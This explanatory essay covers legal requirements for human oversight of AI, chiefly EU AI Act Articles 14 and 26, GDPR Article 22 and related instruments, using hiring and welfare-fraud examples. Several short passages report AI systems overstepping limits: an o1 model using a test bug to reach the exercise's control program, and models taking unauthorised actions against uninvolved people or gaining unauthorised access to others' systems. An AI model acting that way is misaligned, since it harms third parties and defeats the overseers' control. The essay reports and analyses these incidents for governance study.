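# Human Oversight as a Legal Requirement for AI, and Whether It Can Be Guaranteed

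## Human oversight, intervention and what developers do not know about their systems

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means supervision by people who can understand an AI system, disregard its output and stop it. The European Union's AI Act, the first major law on AI, requires such oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. The developers of the most capable systems acknowledge that they cannot fully predict what those systems will do. Lawyers, engineers and safety researchers disagree about how far a law can require people to supervise systems that their developers do not fully understand.

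### An applicant, an employer and a piece of software

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring case in which applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the software transcribes the speech. Another part, trained on the answers of 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each candidate's "fit" from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager looks at the scores and decides whom to invite for an in-person interview, and may ignore any score. The known weakness is the transcription. Poor sound causes errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score of someone who would have done the job well.

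If the employer bought this software from a specialist firm, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. An employer that builds such a tool for itself is both.

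The overseers are the people the deployer assigns to watch the system and step in, and this example has three. The hiring manager checks individual applicants, with the help of a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad audio. A technician follows the scores across whole groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness. The manager can set a score aside, while the technician and the compliance officer can switch the scoring off. Writing all this down helped Gaube and colleagues see that two overseers could each leave a problem to the other, which they might otherwise have missed.

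The affected person is the applicant, who has no hand in running the system and may never learn why no invitation came.

Another company is often involved besides these four. The scoring software may run on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The provider is then a customer of the model's developer and depends on what the developer can tell it.

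Hiring software counts as high-risk because of its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page classes a ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters may override its recommendations, because the scores remain "a primary input" to the decision. In another of the page's examples, background-check software can eliminate candidates before any caseworker opens their file, although the process formally includes human review. The rules for the listed uses were postponed and apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

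### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must take part in each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the difference by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If a manager must click "approve" before any rejection letter goes out, the letters stop when the manager falls ill. If the software sends the letters every evening unless the manager halts it, they keep going out.

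On an older scale of automation, a computer at level 5 acts if a person approves, and a computer at level 6 acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this change in the person's role as one more small increase in automation.

Requiring a person to approve every decision may well be no safer than having a person monitor the system with the power to intervene. A manager with 400 applications and one free afternoon can approve every rejection without reading any of the applications. That manager is in the loop for each decision but prevents no mistakes. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the result as a "veneer of human oversight" on an essentially automated process. Suppose instead that a colleague on the loop has studied the transcription problem, can see the error rates and has the authority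 to stop the rejection letters. This colleague handles very few decisions but has a real chance of stopping the bad ones. Signing off on decisions does not by itself meet any of Baum and Laux's conditions for an "overseer", a word they reserve for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to do so and to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

This conceptual argument establishes that a signature is not enough, but not that watchers do better in practice. Watching is hard work too. Baum and Laux themselves point to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which observed that automating a task can make the work left to people harder while giving them less practice at it. Experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny) give further grounds for caution. One person may also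 have both roles, as with the hiring manager in the example, who uses the scores to get through the pile and is also supposed to distrust them.

A person's ability to intervene also depends on timing. Someone who audits the scores once a week can change next week's scores, but this week's letters have already been sent. Some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency, where a person can at most adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

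### Supervising a system and being able to control it

Supervising an AI system and being able to intervene in it are separate abilities. A technician may notice that the software's scores for applicants with a foreign accent have fallen since spring, but lack the authority or technical means to correct or stop it. Someone with a stop button may also have no way of telling when to press it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

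Manheim and Homewood make a similar distinction between control and oversight. Control consists of operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight is mostly review after the event, or governance from above, in which people detect failures, repair the damage and create incentives to do better. Oversight can prevent harm only if somebody also has control, because detecting a problem is of little use when nobody can act on it. The AI Act uses "oversight" more broadly, to include the power to intervene, as do Baum and Laux. The choice of word matters little as long as readers remember that appointing a supervisor does not create the means to stop a system.

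Engineers have known for decades that controlling a system depends on knowing the system and getting enough feedback from it, and Manheim and Homewood cite early work in control theory that showed this. A car's fuel injector meets both conditions. It runs far too fast for human supervision, but engineers can describe every relevant situation in advance and program the limits in. They cannot describe an AI agent as completely, because that term means a system that carries out a task through a series of actions with little or no human direction between them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, uses the term "monitorability" for the degree to which people can tell what such a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer also lists the ability to intervene as a need.

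### Why developers are uncertain

Conventional software consists of instructions that programmers wrote. If a payroll program underpays someone, an engineer can look for the faulty line and change it.

Developers build today's AI models differently, starting with a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. At first the numbers are random and the output is nonsense. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or fragment of a word. In later rounds, the developer rewards the kinds of answer it prefers. Developers therefore choose the data, the layout of the network and the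 standard of success, but they do not write rules for the resulting behaviour, such as the hiring software's marking down of foreign accents.

The developer can inspect every number in the finished model, but a single number does not correspond to a rule. It contributes to a vast range of outputs, and its effect depends on all the others. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, writes of models on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its site for research on their inner workings, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years Anthropic's team hoped to explain models fully by breaking them down into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help safety within 18 months at most, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The shift suggests that a complete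 account of a leading model is not close, though it is not an admission of failure.

In 2025 the company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and post antisemitic remarks. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* recounts that Elon Musk, who ran xAI, tried changing the standing instructions without success and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. MIRI, an institute that campaigns for a halt to the race towards superhuman AI, concludes that engineers can only patch such faults by trial and error. That is somewhat too strong as a general claim, since further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but developers cannot reliably predict everything else that a given change will affect.

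It helps to separate three things that a developer may not know.

Developers do not fully know what their systems can do, because a test shows only what a model did on that occasion, and the model may be capable of more. MIRI retells a case from OpenAI's testing of its o1 model in 2024. The model was asked to break into computers in a practice exercise, but a bug kept one of the target machines from starting. The model scanned its surroundings, found another flaw that gave it access to the program running the exercise, and used that access to obtain the secret file. The testers would not have seen this behavior if the exercise had worked properly.

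Developers also do not know what the system will do in a new situation. A developer may know that a model can write malicious code but not whether it will do so unasked. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which models took actions that nobody had authorized against real people who had no part in the tests. No real-world harm followed. Similarly, a firm that tested the hiring software on applicants in one country does not know how it will score applicants in another.

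The last is why the system did what it did. The institute published its analysis of the July incident in late October, and Anthropic, whose model took the most serious of those actions, carried out its own. Anthropic has also published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation drove its choices. A rejected applicant who asks the employer to explain a score of 38 percent wants the same kind of answer, which the employer may not have.

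### What "guarantee" can mean

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states, "Developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended." It appeared three days after the date of the Institute's letter (2026) to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. How alarming the statement is depends on what counts as a guarantee.

In the strictest sense, a guarantee means certainty that the failure cannot happen. Engineers come close to this for narrow devices like the fuel injector, if the parts work and the description of the device is right. Nobody can offer it for a large trained model that accepts any text as input. The word "always" in the institute's sentence suggests this strict sense.

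A guarantee can also be a stated probability. Suppose the scoring software completes *n* test interviews without a serious error. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 error-free interviews, the provider can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an employer with 50,000 applicants could still wrong about 50 of them. The calculation also assumes that the test interviews are a random sample of future interviews, an assumption that fails when the system meets a new situation. Still, a guarantee of this sort is consistent with the AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

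Finally, a guarantee can be a promise that someone will take responsibility for failure, like a shop's promise to repair a washing machine if it breaks. A provider could promise to compensate wrongly rejected applicants without understanding its software any better. Manheim and Homewood count liability and the right to appeal to a human reviewer among the remedies that come after the harm. The prospect of paying compensation may make a provider more careful, but it does little for an applicant who never learns that the software made a mistake, and nothing for a harm that money cannot repair.

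People can accept all this and still disagree about whether legal and ethical duties may be left to the system itself. Some hold that legal duties must stay with people and companies, because a machine cannot answer for breaking them. Critics of oversight rules argue that requiring a human supervisor gives false assurance wherever that person cannot in practice spot or prevent errors. Others would entrust certain duties to the system by building legal and ethical limits into its behavior. The most restrictive view is that nobody should release a system until its developer has shown that people can control it.

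## What the law requires

The dispute is about the legal duty in Article 14 of the AI Act, headed "Human oversight", which governs how providers must build high-risk systems. Article 26 sets duties for deployers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law on the practical ground that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they have trouble telling whether someone lost a job or a public benefit unfairly. Some lawyers add reasons of dignity and accountability.

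### What providers must build

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*), so a thorough review before launch is not enough by itself. The Act does not define "effectively". According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), legal scholar Melanie Fink's commentary chapter on Article 14 organises the requirements around three markers, including the overseer's authority.

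Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from using a system for its intended purpose and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that persist even though the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer's role is therefore to catch remaining risks, and a provider cannot use human oversight to make up for an inaccurate model, because the accuracy requirement still applies. Fink similarly says in the Leiden account that the human should not be the only thing between a great decision and a disaster.

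Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build a measure into the system, "when technically feasible", identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The firm behind the hiring software could build in a warning about bad audio. It could also instruct employers to have a second recruiter listen to every interview that scored below 40 percent. Either way, the provider must work out the measure before the sale, and software sold with no oversight measures is non-compliant.

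*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these paragraphs into a checklist for hiring systems. The checklist includes whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible and whether provider and deployer keep exchanging feedback as new risks emerge. The second item is sensible but goes a little beyond the wording of Article 14.

### The five abilities, in a welfare office

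Suppose a public agency uses software to flag applications for sickness benefit that show signs of fraud. A caseworker then decides whether each flagged application is fraudulent.

As with the hiring software, a person's power to decide otherwise does not take this software out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost exactly this example. A flag exposes the claimant to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal, whatever the caseworker decides later. The caseworker's role can still help show that the software performs only a procedural or preparatory task. For instance, software that summarises medical reports may fall outside the high-risk rules if the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

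The draft guidelines have limited authority. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission published them for comment on 19 May 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that they have no formal adoption timetable and that even the final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

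Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". In a non-binding guide, the Spanish AI agency AESIA (2025) suggests measures for each ability and uses a system for granting aid to families as one example.

The caseworkers must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the software flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. It then flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged claimants have done nothing wrong. Caseworkers who know this, and who can see the number of flags by week and by region, can notice when something goes wrong. The software also classifies 94.7 percent of all claims correctly, so a manual that described it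 only as "95 percent accurate" would be truthful but would mislead caseworkers about what a flag means.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode for test environments, in which the software is set to produce some wrong outputs and the agency checks whether staff catch them. The guide's example is an amount of aid that does not fit the family's income and needs. The welfare agency could run a similar test by having the software flag plainly honest claims. A warning about over-reliance in the manual might technically meet the requirement, but it would not show the agency whether its staff are alert.

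Article 14 binds the provider, who controls only some of the causes of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites psychological research that traces the bias to motivation, organisation and context as well as to design. If an agency expects each caseworker to close 60 files a day, the provider can do little about that workload.

The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. A caseworker can check a flag that reads "declared income for March is €4,000 below the tax record", but not a red icon or a score of 0.83 without a scale. AESIA recommends explanations that go from the general to the particular, in language suited to the reader, with counterfactuals (what would have to be different for the output to change). Such explanations work best for software that follows rules. If the software learned its patterns from data, a clear explanation may still misstate why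 it flagged the claim. The Act refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", so a provider is probably not at fault for lacking a method that does not exist.

Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the welfare office, this means that the caseworker can clear a flag and the claimant gets paid. The software would fail this requirement if the caseworker could clear the flag on screen but the payment system kept withholding the money. It would also fail, less obviously, if overriding a flag took a three-page justification and confirming it took one click, because the caseworker would have a strong reason not to override. AESIA advises logging both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. If the log shows that staff confirmed all 650 flags, and three-quarters of those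 flags were wrong, staff do not have the ability to override in practice.

Finally, the overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. Stopping benefits software may itself cause harm. If a halt freezes every flagged claim, 490 honest people wait for their money. In a safe state, the flagging would end and staff would go back to handling claims in the ordinary way. The guide recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation whatever the system's level of autonomy, and a continuity plan for the process the system supports. Its other running example is an insulin pump, where an abrupt halt with no fallback could endanger the patient.

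These five abilities fit a system that produces one output and waits. An AI agent in the same office might search several databases, write to the claimant's employer and suspend the payment before anyone looked. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that Article 14 applies to agents in high-risk uses and proposes that people specify an agent's limits before it acts, as well as watching it work and inspecting the results. It argues that if reacting to an agent's actions is not effective enough, Article 14 already obliges providers to design for this earlier oversight. That seems a fair reading of a law that requires oversight to be effective but does not prescribe the technique, though it depends on reactive oversight being inadequate.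 Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the duty by dividing the work among several agents, because linked agents count as one system where their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other paragraph of Article 14 requires people to confirm a system's output before the deployer acts on it.

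Much of the protection comes from the requirement that the two people check "separately". If each lets through one false match in ten and they judge independently, about one in a hundred will get past both. If the second checker simply follows the first, the figure stays near one in ten. Under Recital 73 of the Act, available on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, the two people may belong to different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their checks automatically.

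The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so much of the rule's effect in practice depends on what each member state decides.

### What deployers must do

A provider can supply an override and a stop button, but only the deployer can assign a capable person to use them. Article 26(2), as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart may show that someone has authority, but it is poor evidence that the person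 understands the software or has time to use it properly.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out conditions for effective oversight and compares the Act with them. It finds "causal power" (the ability to change what happens) and "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation) in Article 26(2), but little that corresponds to its condition that the overseer have fitting intentions. A caseworker who fully understood a case and had full power to change the outcome would therefore meet the Act's requirements even if they did not care about getting it right.

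Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the monitoring duty as only "passive observation and suspension". That is slightly unfair, since suspension is the strongest step a deployer can take. But Article 26 does not clearly require deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms of their own, and it expressly preserves their freedom to organise their resources.

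Articles 14 and 26 together settle a disagreement about whether a human has to be present. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. AESIA holds that there must be "human presence at some point in the process". The text of Article 14 favours the first reading except for biometric matches. But Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign people to oversight, so a deployer that gave nobody the job of using the override would be in breach even if the provider had met all its own obligations.

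### Result or means

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which a party breaches if the required outcome does not occur, from an obligation of means, which a party meets by taking proper care. A courier who agrees to deliver a parcel usually owes a result, while a surgeon owes care. How much the Act can demand of providers who do not fully understand their systems depends on which kind of obligation Article 14 imposes.

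Several phrases suggest that the Act requires effective oversight to be achieved, not just attempted. High-risk systems "shall" be such that people can effectively oversee them, and the measures "shall be ensured". Article 14(1) does not mention reasonable efforts. Under Recital 73, the measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" built-in constraints that the system cannot override and responsiveness to the human operator, although recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. In 2026 the legislators rewrote Article 4, on training staff to understand AI, and added that it does not require anyone "to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy". They added no such sentence to Article 14, but this is suggestive at most, because they were reducing paperwork for small firms, not considering oversight.

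Other phrases suggest a duty of care. Oversight must "aim" to prevent or minimise risks, the five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and providers build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible".

In Article 14(3), "when technically feasible" limits only the measures that the provider builds into the system. If a measure cannot be built in, the provider must still secure oversight through measures for the deployer to implement. "As appropriate and proportionate" adjusts how far each of the five abilities must go, so a tool for sorting CVs needs a less elaborate stop function than an insulin pump. Neither phrase appears in Article 14(1).

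On the most natural reading, then, the provider must ensure that people can oversee the system, but need only take care to prevent harm. If a caseworker with good tools and good information wrongly cuts off a claimant, that alone does not put the provider in breach, but if no caseworker could have spotted or undone the mistake, the provider's effort is no defence. It would also follow that a provider who cannot find a workable way for people to oversee a system may not sell it for a high-risk use.

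A court might not go that far. "Effectively" is a matter of degree, and judges could read the whole article as subject to proportionality. A provider that did what the state of the art allows would then comply. The question will remain open until a case reaches the Court of Justice.

The choice affects what counts as proof. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may miss whether oversight works, with empirical tests, which are expensive and depend on the context. A completed checklist is decent evidence of care. To show that people can effectively oversee the fraud software, someone would have to watch caseworkers use it and count the errors they catch.

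In practice, technical standards will probably decide much of this. A system that conforms to an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act, so a provider that follows the standard need not argue about the meaning of "effectively" unless someone challenges the presumption. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, but the rest, including the draft that covers human oversight, were still in development. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on how open the drafting process is.

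### General-purpose models

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. A firm that builds hiring software on a general-purpose model must meet Article 14's requirements, while the model's developer has different obligations.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give firms that build on their models the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These rules have applied since August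 2025, and none of them requires that a person be able to override an individual output.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, analyses the part on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. A developer that follows the code must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. "Oversight" here means supervising how the company manages risk, not a caseworker's ability to override the system. Following the code does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a standard would.

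Companies could exploit the boundary between model and system to evade the rules. A company might sell a general-purpose assistant, advertise it to personnel departments and state in its terms of service that customers must not use it for hiring. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that such a clause may not be enough. The provider would have to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its documentation, including advertising.

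### When the rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Article 14. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, also to apply by 2 August 2028.

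If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the welfare agency installed its fraud software in November 2027, it could therefore run the software for almost three years without meeting Article 14. A private employer that installed hiring software in the same month could run it indefinitely without meeting Article 14, provided that the design stayed much the same. Firms revise AI products often, though, so many systems may lose the exemption early.

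*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human fallback is real. This overlooks data protection law, which already applies.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

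The article protects an individual against a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act governs the design of a product. The article also makes no distinction between provider and deployer. As the consultant Hennis (2026) explains in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, the duty falls on whichever organisation decides something about the person, whether it built the software or rented it. The organisation can contract out the testing and record-keeping, but not the human review of its decisions before they take effect.

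Two rulings from 2023 make it hard to avoid the rules on automated decisions by arguing that a decision was not "solely" automated. In one, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it took no decisions because it only supplied scores to banks, which then decided on loans. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection, since the agency would have said that the bank decided, and the bank could not have explained the score. The same reasoning could apply to an organisation that supplies fraud scores to others.

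The other ruling, by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, concerned drivers whom Uber had dismissed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the dismissals as automated decisions. This is the closest European case law has come to holding that a review done only as a formality does not count as human involvement.

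In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the same kind of practice. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended some accounts over suspected fraud and suspended or permanently closed others over low customer ratings. The practice ran from 2018 to 2022, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions, according to Hennis. Uber is appealing, and maintains that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, but the authority found "the complete absence of human intervention", so the case does less than the 2023 Amsterdam ruling to settle how much human involvement is enough.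 The Amsterdam ruling is therefore the greater concern for employers who have a person click "approve".

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since moved away from it on this point. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which makes the principle from the Amsterdam case part of the statute. The new rules are otherwise looser. An organisation may now take significant decisions by automated means for any lawful purpose, as long as it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restriction still applies, with narrow exceptions, to decisions that rely on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It would therefore cover a British office that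 left sickness-benefit claims entirely to software, because the office would be using health data. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Britain has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, though some people there advocate a general AI law.

### The Council of Europe's convention, and weapons

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect three months after five signatories have done so, including at least three Council members. Article 8 obliges each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. The article does not mention an override or a stop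 button, and each state can decide how far to extend the convention's obligations to private companies, so a country could meet its obligations by passing a law much weaker than the AI Act.

The convention leaves out national defence, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the instruments with the strictest requirements for recruitment software do not cover missiles. In the United States, the main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which in its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander may exercise the judgment in advance, when deciding where and for how long to deploy a system that will then select targets by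 itself. The directive is also internal policy, which the department can change.

The United States and China came closer to a common position in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the talks, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's December column, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

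## The view that legal duties must stay with people

Suppose the welfare office lets its software refuse claims instead of only flagging them. The office still owes every claimant a lawful decision. On the view that legal duties must stay with people, the office can delegate the work but not that duty, so it must keep staff who can understand what the software does and intervene.

The argument draws on legal theory and on the philosophy of responsibility, and runs roughly as follows.

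1. A legal duty binds only those who can know what it requires, choose whether to comply, and answer for the choice.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything. It has no legal personality (the status that allows a person or company to hold rights and duties), nobody can punish it, and it owns nothing from which to pay compensation.
3. Legal duties therefore stay with people and organisations, whatever software does the work.
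4. Whoever holds a duty can secure its performance either by having good evidence that the system will perform it, or by being able to notice and correct the system's failures.
5. The makers of today's advanced systems cannot supply that evidence. If the duty-holder leaves the work to such a system and looks away, nobody has secured the performance of the duty.
6. So the duty-holder must keep the means to see what the system is doing and to intervene.

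Step 1 holds for blame but not for every kind of liability. Criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that fairly simple causal control over events is enough for strict liability. A weaker version of the step still holds, because even strict liability requires someone who can be made to pay.

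Step 2 describes current law in the EU and the UK, and legislatures could change it, since they have already given legal personality to companies. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, meant to avoid the question of whether machines have minds. But a company has directors who can read a court order and go to prison for ignoring it. An AI system with legal personality would still need people to fund it, and they might use the arrangement to limit their own losses.

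*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that human guilt is partly a mechanism for correcting errors, and that socially useful robots of the future would need something similar. Blame could then improve a robot's behaviour. But developers can already change a model's behaviour through further training, and retraining the fraud software does not fulfil the office's obligation to a claimant.

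The argument depends mostly on step 5, which is a matter of degree. Nobody watches a pocket calculator add up a claimant's income, because long experience has shown that calculators add correctly. If the software made enough test decisions without error, on the same kind of claims that the office will receive, similar confidence in it could be justified. The office could then secure its duty without watching each decision. The argument therefore supports oversight of systems whose behaviour nobody can assure for the use in question, and it would weaken as assurance improved.

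Step 6 requires the duty-holder to be able to see what the system does and intervene, but not to approve every decision. The duty-holder may meet much of this requirement in advance by limiting where the system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A city could keep the car under control by giving it separate lanes, away from cyclists.

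### Reasons that would apply to a faultless machine

Safety is the most familiar reason for keeping people involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, bases its definition of oversight on safety, calling oversight "meaningful" when active human involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

This reason weakens as systems become more reliable, because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the software's wrong decisions but wrongly changes 1 percent of the right ones. If the software gets 1,000 out of 10,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer corrects 500 and introduces 90 new errors. If it gets only 50 wrong, the reviewer corrects 25 and introduces about 100. In general, if *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of right decisions that the reviewer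 wrongly changes, review reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. In this example, review adds more errors than it removes when the software's error rate is below about 2 percent, and the reviewer's involvement is then no longer meaningful in the EDPS's sense.

The calculation treats all errors as equal. Where one missed error could kill somebody, a reviewer may be worth having even if using one leads to many small mistakes. The office also has to know the error rate before it can decide it no longer needs the reviewer.

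Other reasons for human involvement do not depend on the error rate. One is dignity, the idea that a person should not be treated as a mere item for processing. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* objects that automated decisions may overlook individual circumstances and reduce people to data. Overlooking someone's circumstances is an error that a better machine would avoid, so only the objection about reducing people to data would apply to a machine that took every circumstance into account.

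Human agency is another such reason. It covers AI users' freedom to make their own decisions and the ability of people affected by a decision to do something about it. That ability depends on being able to contest the decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR already protects in some cases.

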